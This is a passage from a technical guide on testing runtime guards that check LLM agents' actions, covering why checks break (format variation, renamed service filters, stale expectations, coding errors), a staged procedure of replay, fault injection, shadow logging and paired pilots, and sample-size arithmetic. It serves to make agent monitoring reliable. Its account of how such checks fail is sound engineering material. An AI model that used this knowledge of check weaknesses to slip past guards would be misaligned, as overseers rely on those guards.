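Teams should therefore count three outcomes in their tests: success, a safe stop, and a harmful failure. Based on the SilentGuard results, if the catalogue were faulty for a quarter of the questions, the seven open models without a guard would answer 90% of all questions, and 25% of their answers would be wrong. With the guard, they would answer 67%, with 3% wrong. A plain success rate would hide most of that difference. Which result is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

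### Why checks become brittle

A check that worked when someone wrote it can start to fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent's work.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variation | The agent writes a date as "5 December 2026" instead of "2026-12-05" | Convert values to one format, and compare identifiers and amounts instead of wording |
| Changed interface | A service renames the filter that the probe uses | Run the probe regularly on a case that should pass and one that should fail |
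| Stale expectation | The user moves a trip from Thursday to Friday | Recalculate the expected values whenever the request changes |
| Valid alternative route | The agent copies a project that already contains the folder, so it never runs `mkdir` | Check the resulting state, not the command that led to it |

Harmless variation is normal for a model. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks and found that the order of tool calls stayed fairly stable, with an average consistency score of 0.87. The arguments varied more, scoring 0.69, because the agents changed search terms, date formats and message wording. A check that compares an argument with a saved example will therefore often fail even when the argument is acceptable.

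A changed interface is more dangerous when it makes a probe pass. Of the 15 public research services tested for the SilentGuard work, 10 ignored at least one plausible but wrong filter name and returned a count of all records, which was up to 691 times too large. Suppose a harness counts the rows for invoice 81 before and after a write, but the service has renamed the invoice filter and ignores the old name. The probe then counts the rows for all invoices, so the total rises by one even if the agent recorded the wrong invoice. A simple defence is to repeat the query with a different filter value and check whether the result changes. This exposed 26 of the 28 ignored filters.

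A guard's expected values become outdated when the user changes the request partway through a task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks where this happened, and even capable agents often carried on with the old assumptions. A guard that still checks for the old values makes this worse, because it blocks the agents that did adapt. The harness should keep the current request in one place, and every guard should read its expected values from there.

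A check can also reject a valid route because of a bug. Reddy and colleagues tested a set of checks on retail tasks where the tools already refused forbidden requests. The success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, though the difference may be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a coding error that blocked corrected retries the tools would have accepted. Adding a check for a rule that a tool already enforces has little benefit and can introduce bugs.

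### A test procedure

A guard should pass four tests before it can interrupt real work. The early ones are cheap and remove most bad checks.

1. **Replay saved runs.** Try the check on old traces, as when choosing which steps to guard, for a first estimate of the false-alarm rate. Keep some traces aside until the check is final.
2. **Inject faults.** In a test environment, cause the deviation that the guard is for, and also make harmless changes that it should ignore. Run the agent with and without the guard on the same sequence of faults, as Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues did with fixed random seeds. This measures the detection and recovery rates.
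3. **Log without blocking.** Run the check on live work, record its verdicts, and neither act on them nor show them to the model. This gives the real deviation and false-alarm rates. StateMirror's live test worked this way. For an irreversible step, keep human approval in place during this stage.
4. **Run a paired pilot.** Let the guard act, and compare the same tasks with and without it. Count recoveries, disruptions and safe stops separately.

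The injected faults should include some that persist. When faults disappeared after one call, sending every call twice led to 60% task success, compared with 48% for SilentGuard. When faults persisted, it left 74% of answers wrong, the same as doing nothing. It also repeated bookings, payments and messages. A test with only temporary faults would have made sending every call twice look like the best method.

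Fault-injection tests should also compare fallbacks, because more repair isn't always better. In Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper, the variant that retried had slightly lower success than the one that only checked.

For the pilot, branching each run when the check fires is better than running every task twice from the start, if the environment allows it. The harness saves the full state at that point, then continues once with the fallback and once without. Runs in which the check never fires don't need a second copy, since the guard can't have affected them. If 1,000 runs produce 50 alarms, the team has to branch only those 50 and can use the saved compute to repeat each branch several times. This method doesn't measure the detection rate, because a missed deviation never triggers a branch.

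If branching is impossible, the team should also run the agent twice without the guard. Vasudev and colleagues report that always choosing the better of two finished runs would raise Qwen-3-8B's score on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. This implies that about 11 tasks in 100 fail on one run and succeed on the next without a guard. Without a second baseline, a team could easily mistake such tasks for recoveries.

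### How many tasks a pilot needs

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. A pilot that size can reveal a disaster like MiniMax-M2.1's, but it is usually too small to show that a guard helps. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, only five of 50 tasks fail without the guard. If the guard recovers three of them, the estimated recovery rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 88%. With a disruption rate of 5%, the break-even failure rate could be anywhere from 5% to 18%, and the agent's 10% failure rate falls within that range.

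Five recoveries and no disruptions would still be weak evidence that a guard helps. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, five changed outcomes would all go in the same direction one time in 16.

When an agent rarely succeeds, by contrast, the disruption rate rests on very few cases. At a success rate of 10.7%, 50 tasks contain about five successes. The percentages from the ALFWorld pilot are consistent with three runs of each task, with 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions in total. If recoveries and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time.

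The number of tasks needed depends on how many outcomes change. If a guard recovers 7% of all tasks and disrupts 3%, the net gain is 4 points, and a standard calculation gives

n ≈ 7.85 · (0.07 + 0.03) / 0.04² ≈ 490 pairs

for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. Branching only the runs with alarms reduces the work, because it leaves out the tasks that the guard can't change.

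Comparing two overall success rates requires many runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, even with the model's random sampling switched off. They calculated that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine full runs, or 4,500 attempts, for each version.

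Repeating a few tasks many times is no substitute for having more tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts five tasks with three repeats each as five observations, not 15, because repeats share the same task. It also describes a comparison where one setup led by 0.054 overall but by 0.300 on a single task, so one unusual task can account for an apparent gain.

The tasks should also be typical of the agent's work. The airline checks raised success by 12 points on the full benchmark, but by 30 points on eight tasks chosen because they contained the target failure. A team that tests a guard only on the failures it was written to prevent will overestimate how much the guard helps.

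The results hold only for the model tested. Among the errors that Duan and colleagues collected, Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered from 46% of its own mistakes on desktop tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 66%. As models improve, a guard has fewer failures to recover and more successful runs to disrupt, so a guard that helped one model can hurt its successor. When the model changes, the team should at least go back to logging without blocking and check that the deviation rate is still above the break-even point.
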